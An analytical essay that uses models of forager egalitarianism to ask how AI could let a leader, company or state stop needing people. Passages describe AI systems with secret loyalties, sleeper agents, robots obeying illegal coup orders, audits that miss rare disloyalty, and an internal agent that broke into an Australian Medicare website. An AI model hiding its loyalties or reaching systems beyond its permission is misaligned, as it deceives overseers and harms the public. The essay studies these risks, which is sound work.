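Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, ask why people who could stop a bully came to live under despots. A despot needs soldiers but cannot pay them until he controls a surplus. They propose that people first followed leaders voluntarily, because leaders made them better off, and later had too much to lose by leaving.

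The simulation has 50 patches of land, each able to feed about 20 people at first. Some people inherit a preference for having a leader, and others for living without one. In every generation, the people on each patch who want a leader get one, chosen at random from among them. Each group then tries to produce a surplus, for example by digging an irrigation canal. A group of n people succeeds with probability e^(−γn), where γ is smaller for groups with a leader, so their chance of success falls more slowly as they grow.

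| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of people in the group; the size of the surplus is proportional to it |
| γ | How quickly coordination fails as the group grows (0.01 with a leader; 0.02, 0.1 or 0.15 without one, depending on the run) |
| z | Share of the surplus that the leader keeps |
| d | Largest share a follower's children will tolerate before they leave |
| C | Chance of dying on the way to another group, which is the cost of leaving |

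The leader uses his share to raise more children. The rest of the surplus lets the land feed more people in his group. If he kept more than d, his followers' children move to a randomly chosen patch, and a fraction C of them die on the way. Children inherit z and d from their parents with small random changes, so both can evolve.

The formula shows why anyone would follow a leader. If γ is 0.1 without a leader, a leaderless group of 20 produces its surplus 14 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a group of 20 with a leader. By a rough calculation based only on these chances, the leader could keep up to 83 percent of the surplus and his followers would still get more on average than leaderless people do. If γ is only 0.02 without a leader, he could keep no more than 18 percent. In the simulations, the preference for leaders spread in the first case but not in the second.

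A leader who keeps more of the surplus has more children, so one of them is more likely to lead the next generation, but he also loses followers, and a smaller group produces a smaller surplus. When leaving carried no risk, followers evolved a low tolerance for greedy leaders, and leaders shared most of the surplus. When one mover in five died, followers tolerated more and leaders kept more, and both rose together across the full range of risk. Nobody in the simulation forces followers to stay. Their tolerance rose because families that put up with a greedy leader left more descendants than families that moved.

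Growth then removes the other option, living without a leader on the same land. In one run, a leaderless group leveled off at about 40 people, then grew to about 80 once the preference for a leader had spread. People compete with their neighbors for space and food, and the model's equations imply that a few leaderless people can increase only on a patch with fewer than about 33 people who follow a leader. With 80 such neighbors, each leaderless person has about 0.6 surviving children, and leaderless living dies out.

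Lin and Schank found that movement helped aggressive "hawks", but the movers in their simulation left at random. In Powers and Lehmann's model, followers leave because of what the leader did, so leaving can restrain him. Powers and Lehmann also varied the limit on how much a leader could gain by taking more, which they expect to be low where followers can form coalitions. Raising this limit made leaders greedier, however hard it was to leave. In the model, then, coalitions and the option to leave can partly make up for each other.

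The geography fits the model. Early states in Peru grew up in narrow farming valleys enclosed by barriers, while states formed less readily in the Amazon basin, where farmland was extensive. Deserts also enclosed the farmers of the Nile. "There was basically nowhere else to go," Simon Powers said of Egypt in Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*. Boehm was more cautious in Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014), pointing out that researchers have good descriptions of societies before and after the transition but none from the transition itself. The model therefore gives a plausible route from leader to despot, but nobody has yet observed a society taking it.

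### A leader who needs nobody

The pharaoh's farmers could not leave, but he needed them, so he had a reason to keep them alive. The leader in Powers and Lehmann's model also needs people, because only people produce his surplus. AI could remove that need, which would change the model's result even where people can leave freely.

Suppose a leader has 40 followers who each produce one unit of surplus, and he keeps a quarter, or 10 units. If he raises his share to three-quarters and 30 people leave, he gets three-quarters of 10, or 7.5 units, so he is worse off. Now suppose he also has 400 machines that each produce as much as a person. At a quarter share, he keeps 110 of the 440 units. If he raises his share to three-quarters and every follower leaves, he still keeps 300. Leaving still protects the followers, provided he cannot reach them, but the threat of leaving no longer restrains him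 because he doesn't need them.

Davidson and colleagues describe the same change inside governments and armies. They use the term singular loyalty for an AI workforce that answers to one person or a small group. They point out that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Nixon. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new one. An AI system that obeyed the president would have fired the prosecutor without any resignations for the public to hear about.

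They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since governments and the public will press for systems that follow the law. But they worry that this pressure could fail. In one scenario, a rival power threatens war, and officials hurry to buy robots that replace soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could help that leader stage a coup. This scenario would require AI far more capable than today's, and robots that can do a soldier's work.

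The best objection is that machines could refuse more reliably than people do. Some soldiers obey criminal orders out of fear, but if an AI system were trained well enough to refuse them, every copy would refuse. Davidson and colleagues want this too, and recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to seize power. The disagreement is then over who decides what the systems will refuse, and whether a head of state can have them retrained.

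Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration is an early test of whether leaving still works as a check. *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) lists the conflict among the risks the company disclosed to investors. Anthropic had wanted assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic acted much like an officer who refuses an order, but a government can look for another supplier as it can for another officer, so a supplier's refusal works as a check only if the other capable suppliers also refuse.

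### Societies that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies, without assuming that anyone is plotting to take power. They think states and markets serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labor. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can all withhold what they give.

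AI could weaken this dependence through a series of sensible steps. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, machines could take over policing, and officials could ask AI what the law should say. Each step might reduce crime or improve services, and elections might continue throughout. But a government that no longer relies on its citizens' work loses less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or other rents and so depends less on its people.

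One reply is that the parts of society can check each other. For example, a democracy could tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who live on these payments then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The payments protect people's incomes but leave them relying on the state to stay accountable.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a stronger objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He criticizes such scenarios for assuming that every feedback makes matters worse and that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to form movements and fight back, perhaps well before AI is as capable as they fear, because people act on what they believe is coming, just as a rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail.

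He is probably right that people will resist. But the workers and soldiers who resisted in the past could usually stop something by withdrawing from it, and the scenario concerns what happens when they no longer can. His point about anticipation is more useful here, because people who act early still have work to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that dependence on people was never a strong safeguard. States that relied entirely on human beings still committed atrocities, though they say such systems eventually collapse if they cannot meet basic human needs.

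In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the motives of the powerful. States build schools and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and technology companies offer free meals and laundry because skilled staff could go elsewhere. If AI does the work, states and companies lose these reasons to invest in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers.

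The best objection comes from their own examples. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge for decades. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil, now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Rulers clearly have a lot of room to choose even when their income does not depend on citizens.

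The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think oil-rich rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. On that account, people whose labor nobody needs may still get a share if they can endanger the ruler, as a leveling coalition can. Norway's case suggests that timing matters, since its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine don't consider the curse inevitable, but they doubt that institutions alone will be enough. They also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

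### Do AI companies still need their staff?

These arguments concern AI that can replace nearly everyone. AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of such replacement, because they have the best systems and strong reasons to use them on their own work. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Anthropic's October stock-market filing shows that Claude now writes about 90 percent of its own code.

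Engineers who write little code can still be indispensable, because they choose what to build and catch mistakes. The News International reported that most code changes at Google still need human help. A company like this still needs its people, but it may need fewer of them, which would make their loyalty cheaper to buy. With $100 million to spend on keeping staff, a company can offer 1,000 people $100,000 each or 100 people $1 million each. If the work needs only 100 people, each could do more harm by leaving but would also give up more money.

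Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, with a post that accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. He had worked at both on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

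The resignations won attention, but there is little sign that they slowed either company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its own successors. The company told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will postpone broader measures to pace development until the whole industry takes part. Much of the filing was probably in preparation before Coxon left, so it may not reflect his departure, and attention can take longer than a few weeks to change policy.

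Coxon had also left one leading developer for another, and he concluded that neither was acting responsibly. A Hadza who leaves a bully usually finds a camp without one, but a researcher who wants to work on the most advanced models has only a few employers to choose from, all in the same race.

In an October essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged more people to do so. If enough staff left together, a company like Google that still relies on people to steer most code changes would probably have to respond. If only the most worried leave, the company loses some of its skill and the people most likely to refuse a dangerous order. Foragers faced less of this trade-off, because a bully whose critics had left had fewer people to bully. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust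 that helps govern the company, so staff who stay there also have some formal power.

### Can customers leave?

Customers have more effect than departing researchers, at least on revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. That growth was slow by the company's own standards, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to OpenAI's better models and to users' dislike of several of Anthropic's. LeMagIT lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers as a risk to its stability. Customers do switch, so a developer cannot ignore them. But these customers were reacting to quality, and a company could try to dominate other people while selling an excellent product.

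For an individual, switching can be as easy as opening a different chatbot and explaining everything again. A firm can also switch easily while it uses AI mainly to draft documents. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models. A firm that buys through one of them may therefore be able to change models without changing its cloud supplier, though leaving the supplier would be harder. Anthropic owes the three at least $269 billion for computing and competes with Google, but they also stand to lose a very large customer, so for now each side has some hold over the other.

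Switching suppliers costs more when AI agents run an operation than when they only advise. For example, a hospital's agents may have handled admissions for three years, with access to its records and with procedures that its staff no longer know. To switch, the hospital must move the records, test a new system on real patients and perhaps rehire people. If that costs $6 million and the hospital plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge about $2 million a year more than a rival before leaving makes financial sense. The supplier could use the same margin to impose unwelcome conditions as well as higher prices. This is a commercial version of Powers and Lehmann's result that people will put up with more when leaving is harder.

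People who can switch between AI suppliers may still need AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who avoid it will find it increasingly hard to participate in parts of culture and public life, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. If the few companies with the strongest models all imposed the same terms, customers would gain nothing by switching between them.

A government has more to lose than a hospital if it loses its AI supplier, because its tax offices and defense may depend on a foreign company. Its closest equivalent to a forager's option of moving to another camp is an open-weight model running on its own chips. That model would be some months behind the best systems and would serve fewer people at once, but no supplier could switch it off. The government would also have to pay staff who know how to run it, an expense that would look wasteful while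 relations with the supplier were good.

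## Can others see what a would-be dominant is doing?

A government that keeps its own AI as a backup still has to know when to use it. Likewise, anyone who might leave a would-be dominant, or join a coalition against him, needs to know what he is doing and, before taking a risk, that others will act too.

### Knowing what the others know

Foragers get the first kind of knowledge easily, because they sleep, cook and share out meat within earshot of one another and can tell who is hoarding or giving orders. But five people may each know that a sixth is a bully and be willing to resist him, and still do nothing.

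Suppose the bully is twice as strong as any of his five campmates, so that under the square law three of them together would beat him 82 percent of the time. Each will join only if he is at least 90 percent sure that two or more of the other four will too. If each thinks any given campmate is 50 percent likely to join, the chance that at least two will join is 69 percent, and all five stay home. If each thinks any given campmate is 80 percent likely to join, the chance is 97 percent, and all five turn out, though they are no stronger or braver than in the first case.

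A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If five people separately catch a bully stealing meat, they all know about the theft, but it isn't common knowledge because none of them knows that the others know. If someone denounces him in the middle of the camp, as the Mbuti did with offenders, it becomes common knowledge because everyone can see the others listening. The !Kung who laughed at a boastful hunter could also hear each other laughing.

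Gossip is a slower and safer way for people to find out what others think of a would-be dominant. When two people complain to each other, each learns how the other feels. In a larger conversation, like those Wiessner recorded among the Ju/'hoansi, several people learn this at once.

### A model with gossip and no kindness

In *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017), the physiologists Guillaume Calmettes and James Weiss simulate the 15 males in a band of 30 to find out whether gossip alone could turn a hierarchy into shared rule. Each male has a score that combines his will and ability to dominate with his resentment at being dominated. The score rises from zero at birth to a peak at age 25 and falls back to zero at 50, when he dies and a newcomer replaces him. Nobody in the model is generous or cares about fairness. Without gossip, the man with the highest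 score rules.

Men can also form coalitions. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, g / (1 + (N/150)²), where N is the number of members and g measures how well language lets people share resentments. The 150 is a common estimate of how many people one person can gossip with often enough to maintain trust. A man joins only if he makes the coalition stronger and ends up with a higher rank than he would have alone.

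Calmettes and Weiss raised g in small steps and simulated a hundred years at each one. Below about 0.15, one man always ruled. Between 0.15 and 0.35, the band alternated between rule by one man and rule by a coalition of all 15, because an exceptionally domineering man could still outrank everyone else together while he was in his prime. Above 0.35, the full coalition always ruled. No smaller coalition ever ruled the band. When they added free-riders, by cutting each possible coalition's strength by a random amount, the change came at a slightly higher g, 0.18.

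The model assumes that people want to dominate and resent being dominated, that gossip lets them combine their strength, and that a ruling coalition shares power equally. Calmettes and Weiss argue that any member who tried to take over would provoke the rest, but the simulation does not represent how members treat each other. They derive only the threshold, the suddenness of the change, and the inclusion of everybody in the winning coalition.

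Even these results follow fairly directly from the formula. In a band of 15, the gossip factor drops by only about 1 percent as a coalition grows to full size, so each new member makes the coalition stronger, and the coalition of everyone is the first that can outrank the top man. If his score is 0.6 and all 15 men have 4.0 between them, they reach the threshold when gossip lets them use about 15 percent of their combined strength. The model is therefore a good demonstration that selfish people can end up sharing power, but weak evidence that language made our ancestors do it.

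Under the formula, gossip also has a limited reach. If all members are equally strong, a coalition of 150 has the strength of 75 people, half what it would have if gossip worked perfectly. A coalition of 1,500 is only about as strong as a coalition of 15. In a simulation with 1,500 people and a steeper penalty for size, the population split into about ten rival coalitions of roughly 150 each. Calmettes and Weiss mention larger societies that kept an egalitarian ethos, such as the Iroquois Confederation, and account for them by changing the model's numbers. The exact limit means little, but a country or an industry clearly needs something besides gossip to find out who is willing to act.

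### Planning out of earshot

People who gossip about a bully also have to keep him from finding out. If he learns that they are discussing him, he can attack one of them before they have all agreed to act. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that language solved this problem for early humans by letting them agree to kill someone in his absence and choose a moment when he was helpless. He had no chance to gather allies, so the killers ran little risk.

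Hunter-gatherers most often chose an executioner in advance, typically a relative of the victim, to ambush and kill him. Sometimes the whole group attacked, or one man acted alone and the community approved afterward. A man who killed without the group's approval could seem dangerous himself, and the others might kill him next, so he needed to know what they thought before he acted.

Boehm suggested that chimpanzees also gang up on bullies. Wrangham reexamined the 13 severe attacks on adult males that Boehm had collected and found little sign of planning. The top-ranking male was among the attackers in six cases and the victim in three. One of these three victims, Pimu, had bitten a rival who was grooming him, and the two fought. Nine minutes later, four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu, who died. Alofu, who led them, took his place, so the attack replaced one bully with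 another.

Wrangham thinks planning mattered more than weapons. Signs that humans were becoming less aggressive begin about 300,000 years ago, well after people had sophisticated spears (by 400,000 years ago) and well before the earliest known arrows (60,000 to 70,000 years ago). This timing doesn't fit well with Bingham's theory that weapons started human cooperation. Calmettes and Weiss also treat weapons as secondary. In their model, when attacks became 200 times deadlier in a band that still had a dominant male, the band typically died out within 75 years. But they assumed that its members would keep attacking each other as often as before, and people who saw their neighbors dying would probably fight less.

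The evidence for planned killing in the distant past is indirect. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that nobody can work out how often early humans executed each other. The !Kung who killed /Twi had agreed that he must die, but planning did not make the killing safe, and he badly wounded two people.

Secret agreement also endangers people who are not bullies. A group that can safely kill its strongest member can kill anybody, and Wrangham thinks people with a reputation for selfishness, or even for bringing bad luck, were at risk.

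### What a would-be dominant can hide

A hunter cannot easily hide a large kill or a band of followers, but a company can hide a strong AI system by using it only on its own work. Customers and most outside testers would then not see the system or know what the company was using it for.

An AI system can also hide whom it serves. Davidson and colleagues say a system has a secret loyalty if it appears to follow the law and serve its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. When a robot army is openly loyal to its president, other people at least know what to worry about. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about the leaders of AI companies, especially any who have replaced their staff with AI. A chief executive could have one generation of systems pass the loyalty on to the next without any other human knowing, until armies and governments were using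 systems with that loyalty.

Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that conceal their aims until they have a chance to act. Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalties in AI systems would enable a coup only if the systems were much more advanced than those of 2025. They expect armies to test systems carefully before using them, but doubt the tests would work if the developer's technology were far ahead of the testers'.

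A secret is also more likely to come out when more people know it. Suppose that 1,000 employees know about a dangerous project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is over 99 percent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is about 5 percent. Davidson and colleagues raise the same concern about weapons research, which AI could carry out without any workers who might report it.

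### What a would-be dominant can overhear

In a camp of twenty, the nineteen people other than the bully can form 171 pairs. He can listen to only one conversation at a time, and people stop talking when he walks up.

Without AI, a modern ruler who intercepts messages needs people to read them. Suppose a million people each produce 10,000 words a day in messages and recorded conversations. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 83,000 clerks, or one for every twelve people. The clerks might also sympathize with what they read. AI can do this reading without clerks, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI in government to strengthen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of political opponents.

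The surveillance can stop a coalition just by making people less sure that others will join. In the example of the five campmates, the coalition formed when each put the chance that any other would join at 80 percent and failed at 50 percent. If fear of eavesdroppers lowers people's confidence in each other that much, the coalition fails without the ruler arresting anybody, even if everyone knows exactly what he is doing.

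Weaker parties can use AI too, for instance to search government contracts for signs that one official is gathering control. But the official can search private information that they can't see. AI therefore probably helps him more when both sides use it, unless others can force him to disclose as much about himself as he can find out about them.

### Three months to learn of a break-in

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare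 site, got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
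| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past runs of its agents. It then emailed a public tip inbox, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government's offices accounted for about a tenth of the delay.

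Although nobody was trying to dominate Australia, the case is useful as a rare record of how long outsiders took to learn about something an AI system had done to them. They learned about it only because the company looked and then chose to write. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail if information arrives late, distorted or in too little detail. In the Australian case, the information was late at every stage.

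A three-month delay could greatly reduce a coalition's chance of winning. In the earlier example, where a strong member's strength doubled every month and his opponents added one person a month, their best chance of winning was 69 percent. If the first two opponents notice him only after three months, their chance never rises above 22 percent.

### Auditors, reports and insiders

The US government's main answer so far is a voluntary agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

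The September accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

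The controls might catch another Medicare case, because they are supposed to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They look weaker against a chief executive who wants to misuse a model, because the internal team works for him and his company hires the auditor. If the auditor reports only to the board, the directors will know more, but rival companies, legislators and the public will not. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but someone does have to decide who is competent to do them.

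An auditor also has to know where to look. If a system behaves disloyally in one situation in a million, an auditor who tries 100,000 situations at random has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and want several independent groups to test whether models follow their stated rules. They also recommend that developers disclose what their models can do and how the developers use their computing power.

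Employees can notice things that no auditor thought to ask about, and a public warning from one of them can quickly create common knowledge. Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread so widely within a day that his former colleagues at Anthropic could see that everyone else had read it too. Laws that protect whistleblowers would make such warnings less risky to give, but they would do little in a project where only ten people know what is going on and all of them benefit.

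### Who runs the watching?

People in a forager camp see what others do because they live together, so nobody has to run surveillance. The strongest hunter is as visible as anyone else. Most evidence about AI is in records on a company's computers, so people need permission to look at them, and those who get it learn things that others don't.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the small US government body that assesses new AI models, illustrates the problem. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that a White House office recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, although the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In October,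 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official spoke of coordination problems, which may well be the reason for the move.

Whatever the reason, if the center finds that a company has a dangerously strong model and tells only the White House, only the president can act on the finding. Congress, the states and other companies, which might otherwise form a coalition, would be unable to judge whether he is using the company's model for himself. A detailed public report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals, but the center could tell legislators from both parties what it found without publishing the details. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the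 executive.

Australia came closer to the forager camp's arrangement after the Medicare breach. A senator asked for the correspondence, a minister released it, and anyone could then read how slow both OpenAI and the government had been. Neither side's staff could have expected to keep this to themselves. But the disclosure came after the fact, and it was possible only because the emails existed and the government complied.

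Some facts about AI are visible without anyone's permission. A rival group could use the same satellite pictures to check Epoch AI's estimate of the size of Huawei's data center. This kind of checking is more like a forager camp than an audit is, because many people can look and nobody has to read private messages. A law requiring the owners of the largest data centers to report what they use them for would add to this information and leave ordinary people alone. The pictures can show roughly how much computing power a company has, but not which model is running or who is giving it orders.

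## What changes when power can be stored?

Epoch AI could estimate Huawei's computing power from satellite pictures because a data center stays in one place for years. But a hunter's advantage usually lasts only as long as his meat. If he kills an animal that yields 100 kilograms of meat and his family can eat only 20 before the rest rots, the other 80 are worth almost nothing to him but a great deal to his neighbors.

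A forager with a surplus might try to store it as favors, by feeding people who would then owe him. This fails in many bands because campmates ask for a share as their due and owe nothing special in return. Anthropologists call this demand sharing. It also works on goods that keep. If a man has two knives, someone will ask him for one, so he has little reason to make a second. He also has to carry whatever he keeps. Smith, Hill and colleagues (2010) report in *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers* that 312 foraging societies moved camp about seven times a year on average. They add that frequent moves make fish traps and permanent houses not worth building, and that most adults can make or easily get the tools they need. A man with many possessions therefore has little that the others lack.

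### What is worth fencing

A resource is economically defensible if a defender gains more by keeping others out than he gives up to do it. Jerram Brown developed the idea in the 1960s in his work on bird territories. Suppose a salmon run passes the same bend in a river every autumn and can feed 50 people. One guard at the bend gives up foraging that would feed one person and protects food for 50. If the same amount of food were spread over 500 square kilometers, as berries that ripen in different places each year, a guard who could watch one square kilometer would protect only a tenth of one person's food, less than he gave up. The salmon are worth guarding because they are both dense and predictable.

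Most foragers lived on foods more like the berries. Smith and Hill's team found that 19 of 25 foraging societies with usable records held land only in common, and just two held it mostly as private property. But of 38 societies, nine had hereditary slavery and three had social classes. Settled coastal peoples who did not farm, such as those of the Northwest Coast of North America, had slaves, nobles and stores of valuables.

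Defensibility may also explain why lasting inequality appeared so late. Smith, Smith and Codding (2023), in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, suggest that before about 11,000 years ago the climate varied too much for a rich patch of land to stay rich. Once the climate steadied, a family could hold a good patch, leave it to its children and let others use it in exchange for work. Farming helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since some foragers had ranks and some farmers did not.

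### How much foragers could pass on

Smith and Hill's team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same amount and close to 1 when one household has nearly everything. It equals the average gap between two households picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. If four households own one goat each and a fifth owns six, the Gini is 0.4, about the same as for incomes in the United States.

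They also estimated how much richer a child tends to be when the parents are 10 percent richer. The table gives some of their results. Lamalera is a whaling village of about 1,200 people in Indonesia, and the Ache are forest hunters in Paraguay.

| Kind of wealth | People | Gini | Child's gain if parents have 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in whaling boats | Lamalera | 0.47 | 1.2% |
| Food-sharing partners | Lamalera | 0.26 | 2.5% |
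| Hunting success | Ache | 0.24 | 0.8% |
| Gift-exchange partners | Ju/'hoansi | 0.22 | 2.1% |
| Body weight | Hadza | 0.08 | 3.1% |

The average Gini, weighted by how much each kind of wealth matters, was 0.25, the same as for incomes in Denmark. The comparison is loose because body weight and whaling shares are not income. Inheritance was modest but not trivial, since a gain of 2.5 percent implies that a child of the richest tenth is five times as likely to end up in the richest tenth as a child of the poorest tenth.

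Boat shares, the easiest item in the table to own, are also the most unequally held. The fieldworkers judged that material goods accounted for none of the differences in well-being among the Hadza and about a quarter of them in Lamalera. These weights are informed guesses, and the only measures of material wealth come from Lamalera. Still, they suggest why a successful Hadza could not pass his standing to his children. Skill and health mattered most, and a hunter cannot hand his skill to his sons. Among the Ache, good hunters' sons hunted no better than other men's sons.

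### Trading access for service

Eric Alden Smith, who led that study, had already worked with the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi on how owners of rich land might gain power over others. Their 2006 paper, *The Emergence of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, simulated 100 patches of land that yield between 1 and 5 units of food in each period. "Doves" share their patch with anyone who does not defend one. "Solos" give up 0.1 to keep a patch to themselves. "Patrons" also defend a patch, but they hire "clients", who live on shared land and work for whichever patron offers the best deal. A client spends 0.2 in effort to produce 0.3 for the patron, who gives him 0.25 in return, so each gains 0.05.

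Every run began with one Dove on each patch. A stable system of patrons and clients emerged in roughly a quarter to a third of the runs, and patrons earned about 2.2 times as much as clients. The system appeared in nearly every run when a client's work brought in 0.6, but in no runs when that work brought in 0.1. Making all the patches equally rich also prevented the system from emerging. The cost of defending a patch had little effect on whether it emerged.

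In another simulation, a manager punished shirkers in return for a fee. He earned only about 1.4 times as much as the others, and the arrangement broke down if his fee rose too high, because people then did better without him. A patron is harder to dismiss because he owns something his clients would still want after he was gone.

Smith and Choi left coalitions for later work and assumed that whoever defends a patch always keeps it, but their numbers still give a rough idea of what a coalition would face. A patron with a patch of 5 and five clients earns 5.15, while each client earns about 1.05, counting 1 from shared land. If all five stop working for him, he and the clients each lose about 5 percent of their income, so a strike gives neither side much leverage. Seizing the patch is far more attractive, since each client would get about 1 from it instead of the 0.05 gained by serving. Under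 the square law, five clients who are each as strong as the patron should easily beat him.

The patron can defend himself by splitting the clients. He could pay three of them as much as they would gain from a revolt by all five. This would cost him about 2.85 and leave him 2.3, over twice what the other two earn. With those three as guards, he would have four fighters against two. A bully with no wealth can only promise his helpers a share of what they take, but a patron can pay them now and pay them again next season. The guards could still take the patch themselves and get about 1.7 each, but armed machines that obeyed him would remove that danger.

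### What an owner of AI can keep

Florida State University's *Wealth inheritance at root of economic inequality, researchers say* compares people in today's knowledge economy with hunter-gatherers, because both live by their wits and skill and have few material assets to leave to their children. AI could end this similarity by turning skills into property. A company that trains a model to write software can copy that skill, sell it or pass it to the company's next owners.

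The property takes several forms. Heirs or successor companies could take over every form in the table, so the table covers only the other tests. The entries are inferences, and a few depend on how fast AI keeps improving.

| Resource | Does it last? | Can the owner keep others out? | Does it help to get more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | For years, but their share of the total shrinks | Yes | Yes, through rent or research |
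| Data centers | For decades | Yes, except against the local government | Yes |
| Energy | Power plants last, electricity does not | Yes | Only for someone with chips |
| Model weights | The file lasts, the lead may not | Only while the file is secret | Yes, if the model speeds up research |
| Data | Some of it goes stale | Partly, since others can copy or collect it | Yes, by improving products |
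| Money | Yes, if investments hold their value | Yes, while courts and banks honor the claim | Yes, it buys the rest |

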